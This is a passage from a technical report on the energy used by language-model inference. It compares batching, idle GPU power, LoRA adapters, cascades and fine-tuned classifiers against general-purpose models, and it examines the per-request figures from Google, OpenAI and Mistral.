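Whether storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 saves energy also depends on the batch size. Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons with batches of 8 to 16 requests, by a median of 30%. They used less in 11 of the 12 comparisons with batches of 65 to 256.

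### Short answers gain less

Most of these savings come from generating text, and the shop needs only a label. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured shorter requests in August 2026, using fixed batches of up to 16 prompts. They describe the energy of a whole batch as

$$E = E_{\text{fixed}} + N \times E_{\text{step}}$$

where $N$ is the number of output tokens per request. $E_{\text{fixed}}$ covers reading the prompts and starting up, and $E_{\text{step}}$ is the energy for generating one more token for every request in the batch. A straight line fits poorly at short lengths, where it missed some measurements by more than a quarter, so the directly measured values are more useful. For answers of ten tokens on an H200, a batch of 16 reduced the energy per request by these factors:

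| Model | 512-token prompt | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 | out of memory |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture-of-experts) | 12.6 | 11.9 | 6.4 | 3.9 |

The factor for Llama-3.2-1B and the shortest prompt rose from 6.3 to 11.2 when answers were 512 tokens long instead of ten. Batching helped much less when the output was a single token, which is enough for a label. On an H100, a 512-token prompt took 6.0 joules alone, 2.3 in a batch of four and 4.2 in a batch of eight. The 4.2 joules may be somewhat too high, because that figure implies an average of 749 watts from a GPU rated at 700.

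The benefit of batching probably shrinks more slowly with longer prompts than these results suggest, because most of the tests used a standard attention program that moves a lot of intermediate data. Switching to FlashAttention-2, which avoids much of this movement, cut the energy use of Llama-3.2-3B by 13% for a single 512-token prompt and by 52% for a batch of 16 prompts of 2,048 tokens.

Batching also increased the relative difference in energy use between large and small models of the same kind. For a 512-token prompt and ten output tokens, Llama-3.1-8B used 2.5 times as much energy as Llama-3.2-1B when each handled a single request, but 4.0 times as much in a batch of 16. A single request leaves much of the GPU idle with either model, so the difference in size has less effect on energy use. Batching should, however, narrow the energy gap between writing an answer and outputting a label.

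### Reasoning on a busy server

Chung and colleagues compared ordinary conversation with graduate-level science questions that the models worked through in reasoning tokens. The science questions took 25 times as much energy per answer on average, 4,625 joules against 184. The outputs were about ten times as long, and each token took more energy. Not every model did both tasks, but Qwen 3 32B did:

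| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Conversation | Science questions with reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Energy per token at the largest batch (J) | 0.151 | 0.312 | 2.1 |
| Energy per answer (J) | 95 | 2,192 | 23 |

Long answers fill the memory with cache, so fewer requests fit in a batch. A reasoning token took 2.1 times as much energy as a conversational one, but only 1.5 times as much when both ran at a batch size of 128. The smaller batch accounts for the rest of the difference.

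The 23-fold ratio reflects both reasoning and harder questions. Zähl and colleagues changed only whether reasoning was on, and measured a 1.7- to 7.0-fold increase. That range is a better guide for a customer review, although their test ran one request at a time.

Very long answers also use more energy per token when the batch size stays the same. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with a batch size of 16 and measured 0.55 joules per token for 128-token answers and 2.36 for 8,192-token answers. An answer 64 times as long therefore used about 275 times as much energy.

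### Mixture-of-experts models need traffic

On busy B200 GPUs, the dense Qwen 3 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen 3 30B A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A mixture-of-experts design can thus give a large general-purpose model some of the energy advantage of a small one.

That advantage can disappear on a server that handles few requests. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B has about as many active parameters as the dense Llama-3.2-3B has in total. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that it used 2.5 times as much energy as the Llama model on a single short prompt, but 10% less on a batch of 16 longer prompts. OLMoE-1B-7B used 3.7 times as much energy as the dense Llama-3.1-8B in the first test and less than half as much in the second. An operator who chose between these models by testing single requests would pick the one that uses more energy on a busy service.

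### A 32-billion-parameter model against one with 560 million

The 2023 study by Luccioni and colleagues gives an average of 194 joules per request for BLOOMz-560M, which wrote only a few tokens per answer. Qwen 3 32B has 57 times as many parameters and used half as much energy for a conversational answer of 627 tokens. The tests differed in almost everything else:

| | BLOOMz-560M | Qwen 3 32B |
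|---|---|---|
| Energy per request | 194 J | 95 J |
| Typical output | a few tokens | 627 tokens |
| Requests at once | 1 | 512 |
| Equipment counted | processor, memory and eight A100 GPUs, seven of them idle | one B200 GPU |

Part of the difference comes from which hardware each test measured. If GPU readings missed 41–45% of the server's energy, as in the tests by Luo and colleagues, 95 joules on the GPU would mean 161 to 173 joules for the whole server. That is still less than 194 joules, even though the answer was far longer.

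The comparison shows that the way an operator runs a model can affect energy use more than a 57-fold difference in size. But it isn't evidence that large models are more efficient, because the two models ran under different conditions. When Chung and colleagues ran dense Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same type of GPU, energy per token rose with size. The Qwen figure also does not overturn the 3.4-fold gap in question answering from 2023, since both models in that comparison ran one request at a time on the same server.

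### Static power and small models on large GPUs

In addition to its static power, a GPU draws *dynamic* power, which depends on how much computing and memory access it is doing. If a task keeps only 60% of the chip's computing units busy, the chip still draws all of its static power until the task is finished. A small model often cannot keep all of a large GPU's computing units busy, so static power accounts for a larger share of the energy it uses.

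In the 2025 benchmark, Chung and colleagues found that an estimate based on the H100's rated power overstated the energy use of CodeGemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter coding model, by a factor of 4.1. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, so this implies that the GPU drew about 171 watts on average.

The GPU would have drawn much of that power without doing any work. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) measured about 72 watts for an empty H100 and 122 watts once a program had opened a session on it. NVIDIA's driver raises the clock to full speed when a session opens and keeps it there even if no requests arrive. With a 7-billion-parameter model loaded in vLLM, the idle GPU drew 128.6 watts. The amount of memory in use changed the power draw by less than one watt across the range tested. A small classifier on an H100 should therefore need about as much power to stay ready as the largest model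 that fits on it.

A newer GPU can waste more energy when it is underused. The B200 drew 182 watts when empty and 234 watts with a session open. Chung and colleagues found that the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons of language models. But for small image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the H100 sometimes used less, because such a model fits easily on one H100 and leaves more of a B200 idle.

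Idling is common on real servers. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. In jobs that answered live requests, the GPUs used 48% of their energy while a program was loaded but doing almost nothing. The researchers also replayed public records of request times from commercial services on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Idling's share of the energy ranged from 7% for a Qwen chat service to 65% for a Microsoft Azure coding service. The replays kept the number of GPUs fixed, so an operator that switches machines off in quiet periods could use less energy on idling.

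### One request a minute

Suppose the shop runs its fine-tuned classifier alone on an H100 and receives one review a minute. If $P$ is the idle power in watts, $r$ the number of requests per second and $e$ the extra energy for the work itself, then

$$\text{energy per request} \approx \frac{P}{r} + e$$

The GPU draws 128.6 watts, so it uses 7,716 joules, or 2.14 Wh, in the minute between reviews. The rest of this calculation excludes the energy used to classify each review, which is perhaps a joule.

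The shop could instead use a general-purpose model on a server shared with many other customers. Based on measurements by Vellaisamy and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B uses about 15.6 joules for a 512-token prompt and ten output tokens in a batch of 16. The shop's dedicated classifier uses almost 500 times as much energy. It also uses 81 times as much as a conversational answer from Qwen 3 32B and 3.5 times as much as one of that model's long reasoning answers.

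With more traffic, the idle power spreads over more requests. The last three columns give the number of evenly spaced requests per day at which the dedicated classifier matches each alternative:

| GPU with a model loaded | Idle power (W) | Energy at one request a minute (J) | To match a short answer, 15.6 J | To match a chat answer, 95 J | To match a reasoning answer, 2,192 J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
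| H100 | 128.6 | 7,716 | 712,000 | 117,000 | 5,100 |
| L40S | 105 | 6,300 | 582,000 | 95,000 | 4,100 |
| A100 | 73.9 | 4,434 | 409,000 | 67,000 | 2,900 |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 26 | 1,560 | 144,000 | 24,000 | 1,000 |

The idle figures for the H100 and A100 come from Vadari, and the figure for the L40S, a cheaper data-centre GPU, comes from Lei and colleagues. The 26 watts for the RTX 4060 Ti, a home graphics card, is the top of the range that Zähl and colleagues measured.

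The language model's short answer is the fairest comparison for classifying a review. To match its energy per request, the classifier on the H100 must receive about eight requests per second, day and night. At one request a minute, or 1,440 a day, the classifier uses less energy in only one of the table's comparisons, where it runs on the graphics card and the language model gives a reasoning answer.

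This calculation favors the shared server because it assumes that the batch is always full. If the shared server used 52% of its energy while idling, as in one of the replays by Lei and colleagues, the short answer would take about 33 joules and the H100's threshold would fall to about 340,000 requests a day. However, the figures cover only GPUs. The processor, memory and fans of the shop's own server also draw power between reviews, which raises the threshold.

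The very large gap at low traffic has little to do with fine-tuning. If the shop ran the 8-billion-parameter model on its own H100 instead, each review would take roughly 60 joules more than with the classifier. This is a difference of less than 1%, because with either model almost all the energy would be used while waiting for requests.

### Reducing the idle energy

The simplest remedy is to collect a day's 1,440 reviews and classify them in one run, so that the shop would load the model only once. Vadari found that loading a 7-billion-parameter model took 30 seconds, with power peaking at 124 watts. Loading therefore used at most 3,720 joules, or 2.6 per review if spread over the day's reviews, and a small classifier would load faster. The shop would save energy only if it then switched the server off or used it for something else.

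For reviews that need an immediate answer, a recent NVIDIA driver setting lets the GPU's clock slow down when idle. It cut the idle H100's power draw from 128.6 to 73.1 watts and delayed the first answer after a pause by about 0.14 seconds. At one review a minute, idle power still adds 4,386 joules per review. Unloading the model between reviews would not save energy on that schedule, because reloading it takes as much energy as about 75 seconds of the extra idle power.

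Using a smaller GPU saves more energy. The RTX 4060 Ti drew 12 to 26 watts while idle, depending on the model, which adds up to 720 to 1,560 joules per review.

The shop could also run the classifier without a GPU, on the processor of a computer that is already on. The 350-million-parameter encoder from the earlier example needs 42 billion operations for a 60-token review. Assuming an ordinary processor performs 200 billion operations per second and draws 50 watts more than when idle, the review takes 0.21 seconds and about 10 joules. Slower hardware can be less efficient. Husom, Goknil and colleagues (2024) found in *The Price of Prompting* that laptops consistently used more energy than workstations for comparable models. However, they tested only models that generate text, which keep a processor busy much longer than one pass through an encoder does.

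Operators with several GPUs can concentrate the work on a few of them. Lei and colleagues did this with a pool of eight GPUs, which together used 56% as much energy as when the work was spread evenly. However, the 95th percentile of response time rose by at least 80%.

### Many fine-tuned models on one GPU

A company with dozens of fine-tuned models can share one GPU among them if they all derive from the same base model. A common way to make such models is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an *adapter*. For a weight matrix $W$ and an input $x$, the output becomes

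$$h = Wx + BAx$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the *rank*, determines the size of the adapter. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public adapters and found a median rank of 16. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it adds 131,000, or 0.8%.

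All requests need the product $Wx$, whichever adapter they use. *S-LoRA* (2023) presents a system that calculates $Wx$ for all requests in one batch and the small $BAx$ separately for each adapter. Requests for a review classifier and a contract summariser can then share one pass through the base model's weights. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that ran 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B on a single A100.

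If the 25 models shared one A100 and each received one request a minute, the idle energy would be about 177 joules per request, compared with 4,434 if each model had its own A100. These figures are calculated from the A100's idle power, not measured during multi-adapter serving. Kliukovkin reviews 62 multi-adapter serving systems but compares their gains in speed. The reported increases in throughput over vLLM's built-in adapter support range from a few percent to threefold. Energy savings may be smaller than these speed-ups because a busier GPU also draws more power.

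Sharing has some drawbacks. Adapters take up memory that could otherwise hold a larger batch, and fetching one that is not on the GPU delays the answer. Cached results from one adapter are generally not valid for another, which limits prefix caching. The benefit is greatest for rarely used models, and there may be many of them. According to one account that Kliukovkin cites, a provider had more than a thousand adapters for one model in one region, and five of them received over 70% of the requests.

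An adapter also allows a nearly pure comparison of a general-purpose and a fine-tuned model, because both use the same base model on the same busy server. By the SIMPLE law, Llama 3.1 8B uses about 3.9 joules to process a 60-token review with 150 tokens of instructions and produce three output tokens. With an adapter trained for the task, it needs only the review and one output token, and uses about 1.1 joules. If the server caches the instructions, the general-purpose version uses about 1.2 joules, almost the same as the fine-tuned version.

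## Tests that measure accuracy and energy on the same task

Comparing two models by energy per request is fair only if both do the job well enough, because a model can use little energy and still give useless answers. Zschache and Hartwig found an extreme case when they had language models sort 200 news items into four topics. Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B used nearly the same energy, 4.31 and 4.21 Wh. But Llama picked the right topic 71% of the time and Qwen only 1%, so each correct answer took about 110 joules with Llama and roughly 7,600 with Qwen. Random guesses would be right about 25% of the time, so Qwen's answers were probably in a form that the scoring program did not recognise.

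### Sorting public submissions

Zschache and Hartwig, of the German Environment Agency, took their main task from public administration, where staff have to forward written objections to the right department. They used 378 public submissions about where to store Germany's nuclear waste, each labeled with one of 14 topics. They used half for training and half for testing, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits. CodeCarbon measured energy use only during the test phase, after each model had loaded.

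The small models had two parts. One turned the text into numbers, and the other, a simple classifier, picked a topic from those numbers. In the simplest versions, the first part only counted words or short sequences of letters. A more elaborate version used an *embedding*, a vector of 768 numbers that a pretrained encoder with 278 million parameters computes from the text. The encoder kept its original weights, and only the classifier learned from the 189 training examples. The general-purpose competitors were 11 language models with about 4 to 72 billion parameters. They received the list of topics in a prompt, but no examples. These are some of the results on H100 GPUs:

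| Model | Accuracy | Energy for 189 texts (Wh) | Energy per text (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on letter sequences | 0.41 | under 0.01 | under 0.2 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 0.57 | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 5.58 | 106 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 5.86 | 112 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 48.60 | 926 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.51 | 48.66 | 927 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B (reasoning) | 0.37 | 79.64 | 1,517 |
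| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B (reasoning) | 0.46 | 702.06 | 13,373 |

The linear classifier on embeddings was the most accurate of all 17 models. The language model that used the least energy used about 46 times as much as the classifier, and the most accurate language model used about 400 times as much. The classifier got only 57% of the topics right, so staff would have to check the results whichever model they used.

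Among the language models, Qwen 2.5 72B used 8.7 times as much energy as the 7B version, and its accuracy was 0.06 higher. (The paper's text gives seven times and 0.07, which doesn't match its table.) The reasoning models used the most energy, with little gain in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 Llama used 14 times as much energy as Llama 3.1 at both 70B and 8B, and scored slightly lower at 70B and slightly higher at 8B.

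The size of the gap depends partly on the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B took 37 seconds for 189 texts, or 0.2 seconds each, which suggests that it handled them one at a time. A busy server would need less energy per text. The prompt also made the input two to three times as long. It required markers before and after the topic, so a one-word answer probably took more than ten tokens. Shorter prompts lowered accuracy. On the other hand, the study estimated processor power from the chips' ratings, which probably overstates the energy of the small models.

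Zschache and Hartwig also compared GPUs. Llama 3.1 8B used 5.86 Wh on the H100, 2.88 on the older V100 and 2.91 on the A30, a cheaper card. The reasoning version used the least energy on the H100, with 80 Wh against 138 on the V100 and 176 on the A30. They conclude that the H100 is worth using only when a model generates a lot of text. However, Llama 3.1 8B took 37 seconds on the H100 and 21 on the A30, although the H100 is the faster chip. Something else in that cluster, such as the processor or the software, probably slowed it down, so the result may not hold for H100s elsewhere.

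### Four public datasets

The pair repeated the test on four well-known datasets, with 200 texts for training and 200 for testing. This time, at least one language model beat the best small classifier on every dataset:

| Task | Linear classifier on embeddings | Llama 3.1 8B | Most accurate language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4) | 0.83, 0.0021 Wh | 0.71, 4.31 Wh | Llama 3.1 70B: 0.88, 34.15 Wh |
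| Yelp reviews (1 to 5 stars) | 0.43, 0.04 Wh | 0.58, 4.73 Wh | Qwen 2.5 72B: 0.68, 38.20 Wh |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 0.79, 0.01 Wh | 0.87, 4.12 Wh | Jamba Mini 1.5: 0.91, 8.37 Wh |
| Emotions (6) | 0.59, under 0.01 Wh | 0.56, 4.46 Wh | DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B: 0.61, 670.40 Wh |

On the emotion task, the best language model was 0.02 more accurate than the small classifier but used at least 67,000 times as much energy. On the Yelp reviews, the small classifier was wrong more often than right, so its low energy use would do little to make up for its errors. On the film reviews, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Jamba Mini all scored 0.91, but the first two used about four times as much energy as Jamba Mini, a 52-billion-parameter model with a different design.

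The energy figures for the small classifiers are rough. The same classifier on embeddings used 0.0021 Wh for 200 news items and 0.12 Wh for 189 submissions, almost 60 times as much for about the same number of texts. Differences in text length probably explain only part of this. These runs lasted a couple of seconds at most, while CodeCarbon took a reading every 15 seconds. The language models used so much more energy that the error cannot change which group used less, but a ratio like the 16,000 for the news items is only approximate.

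The language models' original training data may have included some of the texts in the public datasets, as Zschache and Hartwig point out, which would have given these models an advantage. This is unlikely for the submissions about nuclear waste. The small models may also have been held back by having only 200 training examples. Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned whole encoders on 120,000 labelled news items from the same dataset, and they got 94% to 95% of the topics right, more than any of the language models in the table.

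### When only one side has had training

In these comparisons, only the small models learned from labelled examples. Zschache and Hartwig acknowledge this limitation and expect that fine-tuning the language models could narrow the gap in accuracy.

Putting a few examples in the prompt is an easy way to try to improve accuracy, but the benefit is uncertain. *Towards Energy-aware Requirements Dependency Classification* (2026) tested this with three language models that identified dependencies between software requirements. Examples nearly doubled the number of tokens and raised emissions by 5% to 6%, without reliably improving the results. In the tests by Valdes Gonzalez, examples raised GPT-4o's *F1* score on film-review sentences from 87.0 to 90.5 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's on news topics from 91.4 to 90.6. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true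 cases it finds.

The other remedy is to fine-tune the language models too. Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026), in *Tug of Watts*, did this with 13 models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using low-rank adapters. They measured accuracy and energy on the same medical questions before and after:

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Energy before (kWh) | Energy after (kWh) |
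|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.7 | 49.5 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6 | 74.2 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 70.7 | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.7 | 81.0 | 0.077 | 0.089 |

After fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B nearly matched the original Qwen3-14B and used 30% less energy. But when both models were fine-tuned, the larger one was again about seven points ahead.

The near match is also weaker than it looks. The paper's averages appear to give two thirds of the weight to MMLU, a collection of exam questions. On MMLU, the models had to write the correct option exactly, while on the other datasets the software compared the probabilities of the options. Under that second method, the original 14B model scored 66.3% on MedMCQA and 71.3% on MedQA, compared with 60.3% and 63.1% for the fine-tuned 4B model. Part of what the small model learned was probably how to format its answers.

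Each model can also be compared with its own fine-tuned version, which is the same size and answered the same questions. In 12 of the 13 pairs, the fine-tuned version used 16% to 75% more energy. The paper contains no explanation for this. One possible cause is that the adapters stayed separate from the original weights and added small calculations to every layer. When the prompts stayed the same, fine-tuning saved energy only where it allowed a smaller model to replace a larger one.

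### Differences among general-purpose models

The choice of general-purpose model can change the result as much as fine-tuning does. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* reports scores and GPU energy for 86 models on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. All ran on fully loaded servers, and the newest dated from August 2026. For about three quarters of the configurations in the main comparison, another configuration scored at least as well with less energy. The median difference in energy was a factor of 2.6 to 4.8, depending on size class. In the most extreme case, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning used 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B without it, and scored two points lower.

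Turning on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. The score fell in 8 of 44 cases, partly because the models reached the output length limit before answering. In every size class, a configuration without reasoning came within five points of the best score while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy.

None of the 86 models was small and task-specific, but using one of the less efficient ones to represent general-purpose models in a test would exaggerate the advantage of a fine-tuned model.

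### Clinical notes with every model fine-tuned

In an older study, *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT-type encoders and Meta's LLaMA models on the same 1,413 doctors' notes, which avoids the objection about unequal training. The models had to find medical terms, such as problems and drugs, and link them to details such as the dosage. Because every model was specialised, any gap between them must come from their size, their design and the way they ran.

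The team measured GPU energy on 175 further notes. Fifty of these came from a collection called i2b2, which the team had kept out of the training data:

| Model | Energy for 175 notes (kWh) | Energy per note (J) | F1, finding terms, main clinic | F1, finding terms, i2b2 | F1, linking details, main clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.03 | 600 | 0.921 | 0.798 | 0.898 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.14 | 2,900 | 0.929 | 0.852 | 0.936 |
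| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.81 | 16,700 | 0.932 | 0.872 | 0.937 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.86 | 17,700 | 0.931 | 0.860 | 0.918 |

LLaMA-3-8B used about five times as much energy as BERT, and LLaMA-2-70B about 29 times as much. Part of this gap arises because the LLaMA models wrote out each sentence again with tags around the terms, while an encoder like BERT can label all the words of a sentence in one pass.

The gap between BERT and LLaMA-3-8B is surprisingly small, given that the LLaMA model is more than 70 times as large as standard BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. BERT took 1.7 seconds per note, although an A100 can do the arithmetic for one pass over 1,000 tokens in a few milliseconds. Most of that time probably went to overhead or repeated passes over the same text, and a better set-up might have widened the gap considerably.

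Whether the larger models were worth the energy depended on the data. LLaMA-3-70B scored only 0.011 higher than BERT at finding terms in notes from the main clinic, which supplied 1,292 of the training notes, but 0.074 higher on the i2b2 notes. Hu and colleagues recommend BERT when plenty of labelled notes are available and the LLaMA models otherwise.

### Studies of price and delay

Many comparisons with commercial models report money and waiting time, because customers can't measure the electricity. Valdes Gonzalez trained encoders on 25,000 to 560,000 texts per dataset and ran them on two rented processor cores, without a GPU. The table gives F1 scores and the price of a million requests, with the best encoder for each dataset and the commercial models without examples:

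| Dataset | Best encoder | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.8, $33 | 96.1, $843 | 96.5, $1,175 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 94.4, $8 | 87.0, $192 | 91.8, $327 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 94.6, $10 | 87.9, $276 | 91.4, $441 |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 99.4, $11 | 96.1, $463 | 98.8, $752 |

The encoders were more accurate on three of the four datasets, and the commercial models cost about 25 to 70 times as much. Response times differed less. On the long IMDB reviews, GPT-4o was faster than the best encoder, with a median response time of 345 milliseconds compared with 622 milliseconds.

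These ratios compare prices, not energy use. The encoders' price is the rent for the processor cores multiplied by the median response time, assuming the cores are always busy. GPT-4o's price is what OpenAI charges per token, which can change without any change in energy use. Electricity is probably a small part of that price. *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (2026) uses an outside estimate of 0.42 Wh for a GPT-4o request with 100 input and 300 output tokens. Such a request costs 0.325 cents at the prices in the study by Valdes Gonzalez. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 0.0042 cents, a little over 1% of the price.

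Token prices also distort comparisons between tasks. OpenAI charged four times as much for a GPT-4o output token as for an input token. For smaller models, an output token uses from about 3 times as much energy as an input token on a busy server to more than 150 times as much when a request runs alone.

Running time can be a good proxy for energy use, but only on the same equipment. On the H100 cluster that Zschache and Hartwig used, running time and the number of GPUs together explained 99.8% of the variation in energy. A commercial model's response time also includes network and queue delays, and nobody outside the company knows how many GPUs processed the request or how many other requests they were handling.

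Labour can dominate the costs. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) at the retailer Walmart sorted survey responses into 16 topics. RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, reached an F1 score of 96 after training on 21,000 labelled responses. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now an old model, scored 79 without examples and at best 83 with better prompts. Labelling the data for RoBERTa would cost an estimated $11,000, while GPT-3.5 cost $16 for 10,000 responses. On price alone, RoBERTa would have to handle about seven million responses to recover the labelling cost, but hardly any of that cost is for electricity.

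### Combining small and large models

Mathur and colleagues got their best result by using both models. RoBERTa classified every response, and GPT-3.5 reclassified those where RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. This raised the F1 score to 97.5, at 4.4% of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 for every response.

In such a *cascade*, the small model processes every request and passes a share $r$ on to the large one. If the small model uses $e_s$ joules per request and the large one $e_L$, the average is

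$$E = e_s + r\,e_L$$

The cascade saves energy as long as $r$ is less than $1 - e_s/e_L$. If the encoder uses a fiftieth of the large model's energy, a cascade that passes on 90% of requests still saves about 8%. If it passes on 4.4%, as the Walmart costs suggest, it uses about 6% as much energy as the large model alone.

The saving is much less reliable when the small model is itself a language model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) measured cascades in which a smaller model passed a quarter of its requests to a larger one from the same family. The cascades used less energy than the large model alone: 29% less for Qwen, 63% less for Gemma and 26% less for Llama. By the formula, the small Llama model must have used almost half as much energy per request as the large one, so the saving would disappear once it passed on about half the requests. In another of the paper's tests, the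 Llama cascade used 0.5% more energy than the large model. The requests that a small model is unsure about can also be the ones that take the most computation.

A cascade can be more accurate than either of its models if they make different mistakes. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) found this with Jev, a model that customers use over the internet, and IndoBERT, an Indonesian version of BERT. In recognising emotions, Jev had an F1 score of 0.629, IndoBERT 0.647 and the cascade 0.676. But Jev processed every text first, so a team that already had IndoBERT would pay more for the extra accuracy.

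This approach works only if the small model's confidence helps show which answers are doubtful. A classifier outputs a probability for each label, which the shop can compare with a threshold. Confidence can be harder to interpret in small models that generate text. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measured how evenly four families of small models spread their probabilities over possible next tokens. In three of the families, the models gave nearly all the probability to a single token at every step, so the measure could not distinguish doubtful answers from the rest.

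Language models can also help train a smaller model. In *Text2Graph* (2025), a language model labels a sample of the documents, and a small network that uses the connections between documents labels the rest. This took considerably less energy than having the language model label everything. However, a larger language model used more energy to label 10% of the documents than a smaller one used to label all of them.

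### Where small models fall short

Fine-tuning can teach a small model to classify texts, but it adds little general knowledge. Sudhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on about 29,000 medical questions, and its score on the MedQA exam questions rose only from 38.6% to 39.0%. Qwen3-14B scored 71.3% without any training for the task. A classifier also cannot do open-ended work, such as drafting replies to customers.

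Small models also struggle when labelled examples are scarce. In Hu and colleagues' study, only 96 of the training notes came from a collection of sample medical reports. On notes from that collection, BERT's F1 score for linking terms to their details was 0.670, compared with 0.787 for LLaMA-3-8B. Zschache and Hartwig left out every topic with fewer than ten submissions, but a real office would also receive letters about those topics.

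A fine-tuned classifier is also harder to update when the categories change. If the shop wants to separate complaints about delivery from complaints about the product, someone has to relabel old reviews and retrain the classifier. With a general-purpose model, the shop only needs to change a line in the prompt.

A prompt doesn't always convey what the labels mean, however. Mathur and colleagues examined 100 responses that RoBERTa classified correctly and GPT-3.5 did not. About a third of the errors involved texts that were very short or required knowledge of the company. For example, GPT-3.5 interpreted the one-word response "snack" as no complaint, while RoBERTa had learned from the labelled responses that snacks belong under "benefits".

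## Figures for commercial services

Only the companies that run assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can measure the electricity a request uses. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral each released a figure for a single request. Outsiders have estimated many more from a model's response speed, its presumed size, or tests on similar models that anyone can download. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported on 29 September that no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. A month later, Adolf's *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures for the energy an ordinary chatbot answer uses.

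### Google's measurement of Gemini

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed disclosure. In May 2025, the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, Google's assistant, used 0.24 Wh (864 joules) and caused 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent emissions. The researchers all work at Google, and the data come from the company's own monitoring.

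They listed every model behind the assistant, including the supporting models that score, rank, classify and route prompts. They then identified the machines that ran these models and recorded the power drawn through the machines' power supplies for a day or longer. Dividing each model's energy by its number of prompts gave an average per prompt, which splits into four parts:

| Part of the service | Energy per median prompt (Wh) | Share |
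|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (GPUs or Google's own chips, called TPUs) | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for peaks and failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The accelerators used 70% of the active machines' electricity, compared with the 55–59% that Luo and colleagues found for the GPUs in their server. Idle machines added little, far less than the 48% that Lei and colleagues recorded in the university cluster. This small share is consistent with a service that has enough users to keep its machines busy.

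The system boundary excludes the user's device, the network outside Google, data storage and training. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh to compare with laboratory tests. It counts only the accelerators in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. They do not report the length of the prompts or answers for either figure, so outsiders cannot convert it into energy per token.

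The 0.03 grams is a market-based figure, which credits Google for the clean electricity it has contracted to buy. For 2024, the year whose factor the paper uses, Google's electricity caused 94 grams per kilowatt-hour with that credit and 345 without it:

- market-based: 0.24 Wh × 0.094 g per Wh = 0.023 g
- location-based: 0.24 Wh × 0.345 g per Wh = 0.083 g

The paper adds 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware. The market-based total is then 0.033 grams and the location-based total is 0.093 grams, nearly three times the published total for the same amount of electricity.

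### OpenAI and Mistral

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues point out that Altman explained neither the method nor the system boundary. The figure might include idle machines and cooling, as Google's does, or only the GPUs. "Average" might mean the mean or the median, and ChatGPT's mix of short questions and long reasoning tasks is unknown. The figure gives only the rough scale that OpenAI was willing to state in public and cannot support a comparison with a classifier.

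In July 2025, Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2, carried out with the French environmental agency ADEME and the consulting firm Carbone 4. Elsworth and colleagues summarize the result as 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent for a 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat. That is 35 times Google's market-based total and 12 times its location-based total. Mistral specifies the length of the answer its figure covers, while Google and OpenAI do not.

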